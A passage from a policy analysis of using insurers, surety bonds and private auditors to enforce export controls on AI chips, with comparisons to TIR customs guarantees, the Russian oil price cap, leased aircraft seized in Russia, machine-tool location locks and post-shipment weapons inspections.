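In the third situation, the insurer would be better off without the audit, even if it were free. The audit pays for itself only if fewer than about 60 per cent of diversions are discovered with it in place. The insurer would rather spend money on measures that discourage theft without producing a report, such as vetting the buyer or guarding the building.

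The temptation to stay quiet is strongest after servers have been diverted. An auditor that reports 70 missing servers loses a client worth about $14,000 a year, while an insurer that reports them owes $14 million. If the insurer employs the auditor, it could keep the finding to itself and decline to renew the policy. Most insurance doesn't have this problem, because a homeowner whose house burns down or a pedestrian hit by a car will file a claim. Nobody files a claim for a diverted server, because the buyer diverted it, the smuggler's customers are happy, and BIS doesn't know.

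An insurer must therefore rely on someone else to detect diversions. If BIS could find 95 per cent of them on its own, the insurer's interests and the government's would mostly coincide, as the last row of the table shows. The auditor whose report triggers payment should not work for the insurer, and it should send its findings to BIS and the insurer at the same time. The insurer could still pay for further checks of its own.

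Premiums could also help BIS identify risky buyers. Suppose an insurer guarantees 100 companies for $100 million each and expects two of them to divert everything. If it can't tell which companies are riskier, it must charge each $2 million to break even. If it can see that 90 are safe, perhaps because they are listed companies with years of accounts, it can charge those 90 very little and the other ten $20 million each. BIS could then send its officers to the ten. But premiums would be a poor guide if most diversions stayed hidden, because the insurer would be pricing only the risk of discovery. A competent smuggler, who is good at avoiding discovery, might even look like a safe client.

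### Do insurers make their clients safer?

*Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), by the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue, makes the best-known case for insurance as a form of regulation. Regulating behaviour well requires setting standards, deciding who may operate, verifying results and assessing the right payment when things go wrong. The paper argues that in various areas private insurers collect and handle the information for these tasks better than governments, and that insurers already regulate some activities more than governments do. In those areas the law can be limited to simple rules, such as making a company liable for all the harm it causes or for none. A condensed version from the Cato Institute stresses that regulators have no information advantage on average and are not paid for performance.

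Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* argues that insurers set standards, fund research and run audits because they make money by pricing risk accurately. It gives the usual example of fire insurers, who funded the product-testing company Underwriters' Laboratories when electricity brought new fire hazards into buildings. The Institute for Law & AI adds that insurers try to avoid adverse selection, in which the riskiest clients buy the most cover at prices that are too low for them. Cyber insurers, for example, assess a company's security at length before insuring it.

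Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, also law professors, replied in 2022 that enthusiasts exaggerate how far insurers reduce risk. Insurance makes people less careful because someone else will pay for the damage, an effect economists call moral hazard. Insurers take steps against it, but Abraham and Schwarcz argue that these steps almost always just bring clients back towards the level of care they would have taken without insurance. Making clients more careful than that is much harder.

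Experience with cyber insurance gives the doubters some support. Insurers send clients long questionnaires and sometimes require particular protections, such as a second proof of identity at login, but Lawfare reports that they have struggled to make sure these protections work.

Ben-Shahar and Logue's argument depends on insurers knowing more than the government, which seems doubtful for chips. Fire insurers learn from thousands of fires a year, but a chip guarantor would have only a handful of cases, and the two largest are still unproven. BIS also has shipping records and intelligence that no insurer can see. Insurers would probably be better than BIS at judging a company's finances and at refusing customers quickly, without having to justify the refusal in an appeal. Those skills would help keep front companies out of the market, but they would be much less useful for noticing that a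 respectable client has started to sell its servers.

Whether Abraham and Schwarcz's point about moral hazard applies depends on the form of the guarantee. Insurance that paid the buyer when servers vanished would make the buyer careless, or worse. A surety bond would not, because the buyer has to repay the surety. That would add a penalty buyers don't face now, so some would take more care.

### Can anyone insure a deliberate breach?

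An ordinary insurance policy covers accidental losses, so it can pay if thieves steal servers from a data centre but usually cannot if the owner sells them. California's insurance code, for example, bars an insurer from paying for a loss that the client caused wilfully, and courts elsewhere in the United States often reach a similar result on grounds of public policy.

Insuring fines raises the same difficulty, because a company insured against every fine would have less reason to obey the law. The Court of Appeal in London took this view in 2010, when the supermarket chain Safeway tried to make its former directors and employees, who had insurance, repay a competition fine. The court held that the penalty was personal to the company, which could not pass it on. American rules on insuring fines differ by state and may be more lenient when an exporter broke a rule unknowingly, since BIS can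 impose civil penalties even then. A scheme should not depend on insurers paying BIS's fines.

A policy may also fail if the buyer lied to get it, because an insurer can usually cancel cover granted on false information. A front company has to lie about who it is, so the policy would be weakest against the buyers it was meant to guard against.

A surety bond avoids most of these problems. The surety promises to pay the government if the buyer breaches, even deliberately. Generally, the surety must still pay if the buyer lied to it, provided the government did not know about the lies. The bond also fixes the sum in advance as a debt, which is easier to defend than insurance against a fine. BIS should therefore ask for a bond or guarantee payable to the government and let buyers arrange their own theft insurance.

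Sanctions create another obstacle. Most international policies now contain a clause that releases the insurer if paying would break sanctions. In *Mamancochet Mining v Aegis* (2018), a case about roughly $3.8 million of steel stolen from storage in Iran, the English High Court held that such a clause applied only if payment would actually be unlawful, and that a risk of American or European penalties was not enough. A payment to BIS should not raise this problem. But a Malaysian buyer might insure itself against theft and later turn out to belong to a blacklisted Chinese company, and its insurer could then be unable to pay. The insurer would also find it hard to recover money from a sanctioned company without permission.

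### Guaranteed lorries: the TIR system

Customs authorities have relied on guarantors for decades. Under a 1975 United Nations convention, hauliers can carry goods by lorry through several countries without paying duty in any of them, as long as the goods leave each country or clear customs at the end. The system is called TIR, from the French for international road transport. *TIR conflict in Russia* (Wylie, 1998) describes the procedure. Officials seal the load before departure, officials along the route check only the seals and papers, and customs at the destination signs off a booklet called a carnet.

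If the goods disappear on the way, the country where they vanished can claim the unpaid duty from a national guaranteeing association. The International Road Transport Union (IRU) in Geneva backs the associations, issuing the carnets and insuring the guarantee. Like a shipment of exported chips, a sealed lorry of cigarettes must reach the destination on its papers, and a criminal can make a lot of money by selling the load somewhere else.

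After the Berlin Wall fell, a lot of cargo in customs transit went missing. European Voice (1996) reported that fraud in the European Union's whole transit system, of which TIR was only a part, was costing taxpayers up to 2 billion ecu (the forerunner of the euro) a year, and that as much as 15 per cent of the cigarettes sold in Spain and Austria may have been contraband. European Sources Online describes organized criminals selling the contents of thousands of lorries and containers across the 15 member countries.

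The guarantee, normally $50,000 a carnet, was small compared with the gain from evading tax. If a lorry carried 500,000 packets of cigarettes and its owner escaped 2 ecu of tax on each, the gain was 1 million ecu, and the guarantee would have covered about 4 per cent of it at the exchange rates of the time. The IRU proposed an extra carnet in *Introduction of an additional TIR Carnet with higher guarantee* (1992). The carnet for tobacco and alcohol carried a guarantee of $200,000, which would have covered about 16 per cent, and the IRU later stopped issuing it. Guarantors can protect themselves by no longer covering the riskiest goods, but those are the goods for which a government most needs a guarantee.

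The losses pushed the guarantor to pay for checking. In August 1995, the IRU warned that fraud and cargo theft threatened the whole system, and it hired a private inspection firm to check whether customs had correctly signed off each carnet, according to Commercial Motor's *Carnet system under attack*. The firm, SGS, is one of the companies that Aarne and Grunewald suggest as export auditors. This is the best evidence that a guarantor with money at stake will look for diversions.

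But SGS could detect a false signature only by checking it against the destination customs office's own records. In October 1995, the governments in the TIR system recommended that customs offices send the IRU a record of every carnet they had signed off, and this became mandatory in 2006. The guarantor had a reason to make the checks and paid for them, but they depended on independent information from customs.

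Customs checks were not reliable evidence either. According to European Voice, Spanish officers said they checked every sensitive load but spent ten minutes on each, which one investigator said was too short even to open the lorry. Dutch officers checked 1 per cent and spent up to 12 hours on a lorry.

Getting the guarantors to pay was also difficult. The European Court of Auditors (2000) found that customs debts the guarantees should have covered had gone unpaid for years because of failings in the TIR insurance arrangements. Even when the system worked, payment was slow. Under the convention, customs has a year to tell the association that a carnet is in doubt, or two years if someone obtained the sign-off by fraud. Customs must then wait at least three months before claiming, and the association has another three months to pay.

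Honest freight forwarders often had to pay the duty on goods that criminals had stolen, because they were legally responsible for loads in the European Union's own transit system, according to Fraud Intelligence's *Transit reforms*. A server builder that had to post the bond for a customer's customer would likewise have to pay for other people's crimes.

*Customs fraud costs EU dear* (Helm, 1997) reports that a European Parliament inquiry blamed lax policing of revenue and the end of border controls for billions of pounds in losses. The Parliament then asked the member states to act on the inquiry's conclusions (*Allegations of infringements or poor administration under Community transit procedures*, 1997). TIR survived, and the guarantor received customs data. The IRU raised its cover to 100,000 euros a carnet from 1 July 2016 (IRU, *TIR Guarantee Chain*, 2016). The system seems to have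 needed better information before it could offer a larger guarantee.

### Insurers as gatekeepers: the cap on Russian oil prices

The cap on Russian oil prices relied on insurers in a different way. On 5 December 2022, the G7 countries, the European Union and Australia barred their companies from shipping, insuring or financing Russian crude sold to other countries for more than $60 a barrel. Caps on refined products followed two months later. Western governments wanted Russian oil to keep flowing while Russia earned less from it. They had leverage because the International Group of P&I Clubs, a group of mostly Western mutual insurers, covered about 90 per cent of the world's ocean-going ships against risks such as oil spills.

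An insurer doesn't see what a buyer pays for a cargo, so the rules let it rely on a signed statement, called an attestation, that the price was within the cap. An insurer that collected the attestation in good faith was not liable if the attestation turned out to be false. The governments therefore required insurers to keep documents without giving them a reason to question what the documents said.

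The cap seemed to work while oil was cheap. Russia's main export blend rose above $60 in July 2023, and in November Western officials told the *Financial Times* that almost no Russian crude had sold below the cap in October. Many of the cargoes still used Western services, so somebody was presumably signing false statements. In October, the US Treasury had imposed its first sanctions for such breaches, on the owners of two tankers that had used American service providers while carrying crude priced above $75 and $80. In December, the coalition began to require a new statement for every loading, so anyone evading the cap had to lie more often, but the statements were no harder to falsify.

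Enforcement against Western companies was slow. By August 2024, the British Treasury had opened 52 investigations into companies with British links, closed 15 of them and fined nobody, according to figures it released under freedom-of-information law.

Russia also stopped needing the insurers. It and its trading partners bought old tankers, often with obscure owners, and insured them in Russia or with little-known companies elsewhere. The Kyiv School of Economics estimated that this shadow fleet cost about $10 billion to assemble. The International Group told British members of parliament in early 2024 that about 800 tankers had left its clubs because of the cap, which it called increasingly unenforceable. Some ships may have had no real cover. In 2025, Norwegian police investigated Ro Marine for issuing false insurance papers to shadow fleet tankers.

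Governments then targeted the ships. In January 2025, the United States sanctioned 183 vessels, most of them tankers, and two large Russian insurers, Ingosstrakh and AlfaStrakhovanie. The European Union had blacklisted nearly 600 ships by the end of the year. The EU and Britain lowered the cap to $47.60 in September 2025, without the United States, and the EU lowered it again to $44.10 from 1 February 2026. Days later, the European Commission proposed replacing the cap on crude with a complete ban on maritime services.

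The cap did hurt Russia, which had to pay for the old tankers and accept discounts, though the EU's own ban on Russian crude caused some of those discounts. Its lesson for chip controls is that a gatekeeper that relies on its client's word will let false statements through, especially if it loses nothing when they prove false. A guarantor would have more reason to be suspicious than the tanker insurers did, because it would owe money for the breach itself, while they owed money only for spills and accidents.

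A shadow fleet is less likely to develop for chips than it was for oil. Russia owned the oil and could load it onto any ship that would take it. Nvidia and the server builders own the chips until they sell them, so BIS can require a bond from an approved surety before a server ships. A similar problem would arise later if a buyer resold its servers to companies without bonds, so the original bond should stay in force until the new owner has posted its own.

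### Leased aircraft stranded in Russia

Western companies that leased aircraft to Russian airlines had a stronger position than a chip exporter has. They still owned the aircraft, and they had contracts requiring their return and insurance worth billions of dollars. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the lessors demanded nearly 150 aircraft back and did not get them.

The dispute went to a five-month trial at the High Court in London. It covered 147 aircraft and 16 engines with an insured value of $4.7 billion, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *AerCap's $1 billion award in insurance case* (2025). The lessors had "all risks" cover for ordinary losses and "war risks" cover for events such as government seizure, and each group of insurers had reason to argue that the other should pay. AerCap, the largest lessor, sought about $2 billion under its all-risks cover because its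 war cover had a lower limit.

In *Russian Aircraft Lessor Policy Claims* (11 June 2025), Mr Justice Butcher decided that the war-risks insurers had to pay. Life Insurance International reports that he dated the loss to 10 March 2022, when Russia banned the export of aircraft, and attributed it to an act or order of the Russian government. AerCap received $1.035 billion, all that remained under its war-risks limit.

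Some insurers had tried to withdraw by sending cancellation notices from 28 February 2022, to take effect from 8 March, two days before the date of the loss. The judge held that the notices came too late because the aircraft were already in the "grip of the peril", according to Mishcon de Reya's *The impact of Russian aircraft losses on the aviation and insurance industries*. The insurers also argued that American and European sanctions prohibited them from paying, according to Stewarts, a law firm. Hausfeld's *Aviation disputes legal update on the Russian aircraft lessor policy claims* notes that the judge rejected this argument too.

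On 31 March 2026, the Court of Appeal let Chubb, Fidelis and Lloyd's challenge the ruling, including whether the aircraft were a total loss at all, according to the barristers' chambers 7KBW. The hearing was expected to last up to five days (Insurance Journal, 2026). The lessors have also claimed on separate policies that the Russian airlines took out locally and London insurers reinsured. A trial of those claims, under Russian law, was listed for October 2026.

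The insurers fought for more than three years over which policy applied, even though everybody knew who had the aircraft. A chip guarantor could make similar arguments. If the Malaysian government took over the data centre or refused to let inspectors in, the guarantor could argue that the buyer had diverted nothing. To prevent this, BIS would have to write the bond so that it pays whenever a server is unaccounted for after, say, 60 days, whatever the reason. Sureties would charge more for that, and some would refuse to cover countries they thought unstable.

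A single decree also stranded all the aircraft at once. If 200,000 bonded chips were in one country, a similar decree there would make guarantors liable for $5 billion in a day, more than the insured value of everything in the London case. Insurers handle such risks by setting low limits, buying reinsurance and reserving the right to cancel at short notice. BIS could accept cancellation for future shipments, but cover for servers already delivered should continue. The bond should also require the surety to pay first and dispute the cause afterwards, to avoid a wait of several years.

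## Would the scheme work for other goods that must stay where they were sold?

Buyers of chipmaking equipment, precision machine tools and missiles also usually have to promise not to pass them on without permission, and Western governments would like to keep ordinary electronic parts out of Russian weapons. Private auditors could try to count any of these goods, but the count would be cheap and informative for some and useless for others.

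### What makes a good suitable

The 500 servers in Malaysia are a fairly easy case, for five reasons that may not apply elsewhere:

- The rule can name an item and a place, so an inspector can settle whether the buyer complied by looking. This fails if the breach is a forbidden use, or if honest buyers are expected to use the goods up or sell them on.
- Each item has an identity that is hard to copy. A chip can sign a random number with its built-in key, while a label comes off with a hair dryer.
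- Most of the value sits at a few sites, so one visit protects a lot of money.
- The supplier can still hurt a dishonest buyer after the sale by refusing it parts, service, software or the next delivery.
- Somebody has a legal right to enter the site, through a contract, a treaty or the owner's consent.

A scheme can make up for some of these traits if they are missing. If the supplier has no leverage over the buyer, a bond can provide it, and if labels are easy to copy, the inspector can switch the equipment on and test it. A missing right to enter is much harder to make up for. And if the rule doesn't depend on where an item is, an inspector who gets inside has nothing to check.

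### Why value per site decides the cost

At the rate worked out for chips, 4.7 visits a year at $3,000 each, a site costs about $14,100 a year whatever it holds. The burden on the buyer is therefore:

yearly cost as a share of value = (4.7 × $3,000) ÷ value of the goods at the site

| Site | Value of the goods | Yearly cost of audits |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre with 5,600 AI chips | $280 million | 0.005% |
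| Malaysian company's 500 servers | $125 million | 0.01% |
| Workshop with machine tools | $300,000 | 4.7% |
| Small dealer in electronic parts | $20,000 | 70% |

The $300,000 figure for the workshop is the average value of a shipment of Japanese machine tools and parts to Russia in 2024, based on customs records discussed below. The dealer is hypothetical. For the buyer to pay no more than 1 per cent of the goods' value a year, the site has to hold at least $1.4 million of goods.

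How long a buyer keeps the goods also matters. If the workshop keeps its machines for 20 years, the audits will cost a total of $282,000, nearly as much as the machines did. One random visit a year would cut the cost to 1 per cent, but the chance of detecting a diversion within six months would fall from 95 to about 41 per cent.

This ratio matters most when the buyer pays. A government that pays for its own inspections can instead weigh their cost against the harm the good could do. A shoulder-fired missile may be worth less than an AI server, but a terrorist could use it to shoot down an airliner, so a government might reasonably spend more on tracking the missile than it cost to buy.

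### Chipmaking equipment: the machine stays and the use changes

On cost, chipmaking equipment is an even better candidate than chips, because the machines are expensive, relatively few factories use them, and their makers know where they installed each one. But the main worry is misuse rather than smuggling. Aarne and Grunewald describe how Chinese factories have reportedly imported equipment legally to make older types of chip, then used it to make advanced ones, which the rules prohibit.

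A lithography machine, for example, prints circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. A factory can pass a wafer through an older machine several times to make finer features than the machine prints in one pass. The factory could therefore switch from permitted to forbidden chips without moving the machine, and an auditor who checked its serial number every week would not detect the change.

The auditor could detect the breach only by examining the machine's logs, the production recipes or the wafers, which are among a chipmaker's most closely guarded secrets. The factory could say that an unusual recipe was an experiment, and the auditor would need an expert to dispute it. A bond would have the same weakness, because the surety would refuse to pay until somebody proved what the machine was making.

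There are two better sources of evidence. The maker's engineers may see how the factory uses a machine when they service it, though their employer wants to keep the customer. Outside analysts can also buy the factory's chips and measure the circuits under a microscope without anyone's permission, but only after the chips are on sale, and the measurements won't show which machine was responsible.

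A location audit could still catch an approved factory that handed a machine to a blacklisted one nearby. But such transfers are a small part of the problem, and BIS would be paying to certify factories that might be breaking the more important rule.

### Machine tools: a lock instead of an inspector

A machine tool cuts or grinds metal into precise shapes. Advanced ones follow a computer program, a method called computer numerical control (CNC). A CNC lathe that makes car parts can also make parts for missiles or for the centrifuges that enrich uranium. Many governments therefore control exports of the most precise models.

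Some Japanese manufacturers tackled diversion by making machines that stop working when moved. American Machinist's *Machine Tools as WMDs* reports that one of them, Marubeni Citizen, fitted motion detectors in 2001 to machines bound for Asian countries and made them standard on all new machines in April 2007. After each move, the machine will restart only with a new password from the manufacturer. American Machinist's *Mazak Makes a Stand on Export Control Compliance* describes a similar lock on Mazak's machines.

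*For Users of Machine Tools made in Japan* (2024), a notice from the Japan Machine Tool Builders' Association, warns that these devices can shut a machine down after strong vibration or a change of location. It also says that an owner may need consent from Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry before reselling or moving a machine, even a used one. The buyer has often signed a promise to ask the supplier first.

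The manufacturer DMG MORI describes the strictest procedure in its *Export Control*. It says it fits every machine with a device that uses satellite positioning. Before a new machine can start, authorized staff register its destination and the name of the employee who will visit. That employee takes a location reading on site, and the machine starts only if the reading matches the registered destination. If someone later moves the machine without permission, it will not start.

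A machine tool with a lock that disables it if it is moved won't run after a theft unless the thief can defeat the lock, whereas stolen servers work anywhere. The lock also works in the smallest workshops, where paying for auditors' visits would make no sense.

### How machine tools reached Russia anyway

In August 2025, Ukraine's sanctions commissioner, Vladyslav Vlasiuk, described a Japanese economy ministry investigation into lathes made by the Japanese company Tsugami. More than 300 had gone missing after Tsugami sold them to seven Chinese companies, and investigators had traced about 30 to Russia (Prots, 2025, *Japan says Russian military obtained banned machine tools via Chinese firms*). Japan ordered Tsugami to stop dealing with the seven companies and, because the machines could not be disabled remotely, to stop supporting those in Russia.

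The trade seems to have been much larger than 30 machines. Russian customs records analysed in *Yen don't stink*, by the investigative news site The Insider, show that imports of Tsugami machines and parts rose from $2.5 million in 2021 to $62 million in 2024, mostly through China. The ministry told The Insider that Japanese equipment does not go directly to Russia and that it was working to identify the intermediaries.

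Only four of the 206 shipments in 2024 were marked as used. This matters because a detector that responds to a move after the first installation protects against resale by the original user, but not against a distributor sending a new lathe to Russia in its crate, since the first installation would take place there. DMG MORI's procedure closes this gap by requiring an employee at the first installation, but a company that sells through distributors may not want to send its own staff to every workshop.

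The distributors had little to lose. *“Lost” Machines* (2025), by the Ukrainian investigative group StateWatch, reports that the biggest of them, Ele Technology, was registered in April 2022, two months after the invasion, and shipped $49 million of lathes and parts to Russia in less than ten months of 2024. The shipments continued at least until the United States imposed sanctions on the company that October. The Russian buyer AMG bought nearly nine-tenths of the year's supply, although it had been under American sanctions since late 2023.

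StateWatch's journalists also posed as managers of a Russian radar company and asked a Chinese distributor for a Tsugami lathe. The distributor replied it could not currently supply Tsugami equipment to Russia. It later said it could not deliver machines from Japan, but offered any model from Tsugami's factory in China and asked for no information about the buyer.

### When the supplier's leverage runs out

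A machine tool needs spare parts, fluids and software for decades, so its maker should have more influence over the owner than a chip designer has. The maker loses that influence if somebody else can supply the parts. Yurchenko (2026), in *Investigation*, used leaked documents to show how Galika-Service, the Russian arm of a Swiss machinery dealer, kept Western machine tools running in Russian arms factories during the war. It had contracts worth nearly $3 million with 87 Russian clients, 51 of them in the defence sector. Its largest client, with contracts worth nearly $800,000, was Kalashnikov, which makes rifles, drones and guided missiles. Galika-Service employed people to find spare parts around the world, and customs data show how it imported them despite sanctions.

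These sums are small compared with what the weapons are worth to Russia, so a boycott by the original manufacturers seems to make repairs slower and more expensive without stopping them. Allen Maggard, an analyst at the research group C4ADS, told Yurchenko that the European Union should target parts and consumables, since the machines are already in Russia.

Sometimes the controlled item is a component inside someone else's product. The Insider's *German firm Priminer supplied CNC machines to Russian arms manufacturers despite sanctions* (2026), which summarizes an investigation by the German newspaper *Die Zeit*, says that many of the machines the German-Chinese manufacturer Priminer supplied to Russia contained Siemens control systems. *New Information on Shenyang Machine Tool Company’s Illicit Sales* (Albright and Faragasso, 2025) reports that the Chinese company Shenyang sold North Korea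 machine tools that ran on controlled Western software, although the supplier country had banned the software's re-export. An auditor tracking the software would have had to follow another company's machines.

Other sales may break no rule. The Japanese newspaper Nikkei reviewed more than 900 bidding and contract documents from China's main nuclear weapons laboratory and found that it had bought many Western machine tools through tenders. According to the team's own summary, Online Journalism Awards' *Western machine tools evade sanctions to fuel China's nuclear program*, the trades appear to have been legal for the Western companies. Table.Media's *German machines in China's nuclear program* (2023) lists DMG MORI among the companies whose products may have reached the laboratory, so even a firm with strict procedures may be exposed. An auditor can only check whether a machine is where it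 is authorized to be, so an audit will find no breach if the rule allows a dealer to resell the machine within China.

### Auditing the seller

Visiting every workshop would cost too much, but auditors could visit a sample of each distributor's customers. Suppose a Chinese distributor sells 100 lathes a year for $30 million and sends 20 of them to Russia. If an auditor picks 14 of the 100 at random and asks to see them, there is about a 95 per cent chance that at least one will be missing. At $3,000 each, the visits would cost $42,000, or 0.14 per cent of the sales.

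The distributor would then have to explain the missing machine or lose its supply. Tsugami could require the audits in its contracts. A bond from each distributor would deter companies like Ele Technology, which can otherwise close and reopen under another name. Customers would have to agree at purchase to later visits, and some Chinese customers would refuse.

An even cheaper test is for an auditor to pose as a Russian buyer, as the journalists did, and find out by email whether a distributor will break the rules. Governments can test garages in a similar way, by sending in a dirty car to see if it passes. The emails won't find machines that are already in Russia, but they could identify which sellers to stop supplying. Distributors would learn to be careful with strangers, so the test would work best on new or careless distributors.

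The size of the market is a problem for any of these methods. Over 100,000 of Tsugami's roughly 200,000 lathes are in China, according to *Financial Times* figures that StateWatch cites, so the 300 missing ones are about 0.3 per cent of the lathes there. Tsugami is also one manufacturer among hundreds. By November 2025, Ukrainian military intelligence had listed 1,404 machine tools from 378 foreign companies in its database of equipment used by Russian arms makers, an average of fewer than four per company, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Ukrainian Govt exposes foreign technology fuelling Russia's war*. BIS can cover most AI chips by dealing with Nvidia and a few server builders, but a scheme for machine tools would need the cooperation of many governments and companies, including Chinese ones. China supplied 80 to 90 per cent of Russia's machine tool imports in 2023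 and 2024, according to a report summarized in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Chinese cos. become leading supplier of CNC machinery for Russian defence sector*.

### Weapons: inspections by appointment

Weapons have the clearest location goal of the goods considered here, because a missile or a rifle has a serial number and the buyer is not supposed to part with it. Governments already inspect some weapons after export. In the United States, the State Department's Blue Lantern programme, begun in 1990, covers weapons that companies sell abroad, and the Defense Department's Golden Sentry programme, added in 2001, covers sales between governments.

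Some European countries started later and on a much smaller scale. The figures below come from *Post-shipment Control Measures* (Varisco, Brockmann and Robin, 2020), a paper from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

| Country | Inspections | Who makes them | Goods covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (Blue Lantern) | 102 in 2019 | Embassy staff | Weapons sold by companies |
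| Switzerland | 46 in 32 countries from 2012 to 2020 | Licensing officials, with one funded post | Finished weapons, but not ammunition |
| Germany | 9 from 2017 to 2020 | Licensing officials, with two posts | Small arms, during a pilot phase |
| Czechia | Up to 10 a year | Embassy staff | Mostly heavy equipment, never ammunition |

The 102 American inspections amounted to less than 0.5 per cent of the licence applications assessed that year. Officials documented five unauthorized transfers, or about one for every 20 inspections. BIS found signs of a breach at a similar rate, 5.6 per cent, in its Russia-related checks. We can't estimate from either figure how many weapons go missing overall, because officials choose whom to visit and presumably look where they expect trouble.

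German inspectors had found no violations by the end of 2020, but nine inspections are weak evidence. Even if 28 per cent of Germany's customers had passed weapons on, there would still be a 5 per cent chance that nine customers chosen at random had all kept theirs.

The diversions that led to these programmes came to light in other ways. Howitzers that Switzerland had sold to the United Arab Emirates turned up in Morocco, and Swiss hand grenades sold to the Emirates turned up in Syria. German G36 rifles turned up in Libya and Mexico. Weapons can also disappear long after a sale. Sweden delivered portable rocket launchers to Venezuela in the 1980s, and Colombian guerrillas had them in 2008. An inspector who visited two or three years after delivery, as German officials usually do, might have found every launcher in place.

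If a rifle turns up in the wrong country, its serial number can lead investigators to the original buyer even if nobody has inspected the rifle since the sale. The exporting government can then refuse the buyer's next purchase. Penalties might therefore work with few inspections, provided that enough lost weapons are recovered with their markings intact.

### Who lets the inspector in

Most weapons buyers are governments, and an inspector can enter an army depot only if the government agrees. A Swiss inspection takes six to nine months from start to finish and a German one six to 12, mostly because officials have to find the right ministry, explain the purpose and arrange the visit. At the $300,000 a year per employee that CNAS assumed for its chip programme, with one full-time post and five to ten inspections a year, each Swiss inspection would cost $30,000 to $60,000. That is ten to 20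 times the estimate for a data centre visit, and it excludes travel and the embassies' time.

Armies also know about the visits in advance. *Post-shipment On-site Inspections of Military Materiel* (Bromley, Brockmann and Varisco, 2021) reports that Switzerland has sometimes asked an army to gather its weapons at one to three places. India accepted American inspections after the two sides agreed that India could choose the time and place. An army that has sold 50 rifles has months to borrow replacements, although their serial numbers would have to match.

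Buyers can go to another exporter, too. Some of South Africa's main customers rejected its inspection clause in 2020 and threatened to switch suppliers, so South Africa reportedly rewrote the clause so that checks would be made "through diplomatic process". An unnamed Arab state reportedly gave up buying German weapons rather than accept inspections. Like Chile's vehicle test stations, strict exporters lose customers to lenient ones. Common rules among exporters would help, and SIPRI recommends them. But only one of the 21 governments in its survey reported that a buyer had refused a clause, so the problem may affect few sales outside some large deals.

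Governments respond by concentrating on a few cases. *Post-shipment On-site Inspections* (Bromley, Héau and Maletta, 2022) distinguishes the United States, which inspects broadly, from states that inspect only certain weapons and riskier destinations, and from states that have the power to inspect but have hardly used it. The paper also recommends helping buyers guard and record their stockpiles, since thieves and corrupt officials take weapons that the buyer's government meant to keep.

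Private inspectors could play a modest part. United Nations guidance on small arms allows the exporting state to hire a contractor, or the two states to agree on an independent party. The European Union funds iTrace, a project through which national authorities can ask Conflict Armament Research, which traces weapons in war zones, to verify deliveries. A private firm might seem less like an agent of a foreign power, and it could cover countries where a small exporter has no embassy, but it would still need the army's permission to inspect. A bond would be awkward because a surety that had paid out would have to recover the money from a foreign government.

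Video might reduce the cost of inspections. In August 2021, Mexican authorities showed German officials some of their German weapons and serial numbers by video from 21 locations, with physical checks to follow. Inspecting by video instead of in person sacrifices less for a rifle than for a server, because a rifle has no cryptographic key to test.

### Common electronic parts: nothing to count

According to Prots, Russian arms makers rely heavily on American, European and Asian components, which they get through Chinese and Hong Kong suppliers. In July 2025, Ukraine imposed sanctions on five Chinese companies for supplying components for Shahed-type attack drones. Many of the parts in such weapons are also used in cars and household appliances made all over the world.

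The small dealer in the cost table might hold 10,000 such chips at $2 each. Even if it could afford the inspectors' visits, they would serve no purpose, because a dealer's parts are meant to be sold, and honest customers solder them into washing machines that they ship abroad. An ordinary part usually carries a type number and perhaps a batch code, but no unique identifier, so an inspector could not tell a missing chip from a sold one.

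Larger stocks don't solve this. A distributor with $280 million of parts could easily afford the audits, but an auditor could check only its sales records and whether its customers exist. Similarly, Switzerland and Czechia leave ammunition out of their inspections because buyers are expected to use it up.

Auditing sales records may be worth doing anyway. A distributor should notice if a washing machine maker buys ten times as many chips as it could use, and an auditor could check whether the distributor asked why. Banks have procedural duties of this kind. The government would learn whether a distributor was careful, but not where the parts went. A bond would add little. A $2 part recovered from a drone can rarely be traced to one sale, so there would usually be no breach to charge against anyone's bond.

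Officials can still act against the dealers with sanctions, customs data and test purchases. AMG's experience suggests that this works slowly. The Russian importer's revenue grew almost sixfold in 2024, the year after the United States blacklisted it.

### Do makers and governments already do this better?

A private auditor may be unnecessary if a manufacturer can lock a machine or a defence attaché can look at a missile. For machine tools, this objection is largely right, because a lock works all the time and needs no visits after installation. Ukrainian military intelligence (GUR) wants governments to build on such locks. *ГУР розширює перелік іноземного обладнання у російському ВПК* (2026), from the Ukrainian outlet Інше ТВ, reports that in April 2026 the agency asked for compulsory satellite trackers without which equipment would not run, visits by manufacturers to the declared site,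 rules for the second-hand market, and limits on parts, fluids and software. UNN's *The GUR identified 50 foreign machine tools* reports that, according to the agency, Russian companies lease equipment to hide who is using it. A lock tied to a location would work regardless of whose name is on the lease.

But leaving everything to manufacturers is risky, because they profit from the sales and their own staff may break the rules. DMG MORI (2024) disclosed that employees it had kept in Moscow for administrative work had sold 122 machines from its Russian factory without authorized managers' knowledge. The company said it had identified three buyers, all civilian, but could not rule out illegal deliveries by third parties. NTI, a nuclear security organization, describes an older case in which international inspectors found a precision measuring device made by the Japanese company Mitutoyo in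 a facility from Libya's abandoned nuclear weapons programme. Mitutoyo had sent the device to its Malaysian subsidiary, which sold it on.

An auditor could check the manufacturer instead of the workshop. It would compare the list of machines sold with the list of machines activated and their registered locations, then visit a small random sample. If only 900 of 1,000 machines sold had been activated, the auditor would ask about the other 100. One office visit would cover a whole year's sales, so the cost per site would no longer matter much. The machines would need a lock that requires activation when they are first installed, and the auditor would need to report directly to BIS or its Japanese counterpart.

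Governments are better inspectors of exported weapons than private firms are. They have embassies, defence attachés and influence over the buyer's other purchases, and an army is more likely to open a depot to an ally than to an accounting firm. International inspectors at nuclear plants are in an even stronger position because treaties give them access. Private firms could do some of the counting in both fields, but they would depend on access that governments had negotiated.

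The objection also partly applies to AI chips, because Nvidia now requires many foreign cloud companies to install its monitoring software. But Nvidia, like the toolmakers, has an interest in making sales, and independent visits to the largest sites are cheap enough to add to its own checks.

### Scoring the goods

The scores below show how well each good suits private auditing. "High" in the leverage column means the supplier can still impose a serious penalty on the buyer after the sale.

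| Good | Definite location goal | Identity hard to copy | Value per site | Supplier's leverage | Access to the site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | High | High | High at large data centres, low at small sites | Medium | Medium |
| Chipmaking equipment | Low, since the main breach is forbidden use | High | High | High | Medium |
| Machine tools | Medium | Medium | Low at workshops, higher at distributors | Medium | Medium |
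| Major weapons | High | High | High | High | Low |
| Small arms | High | Medium | Low to medium | Low | Low |
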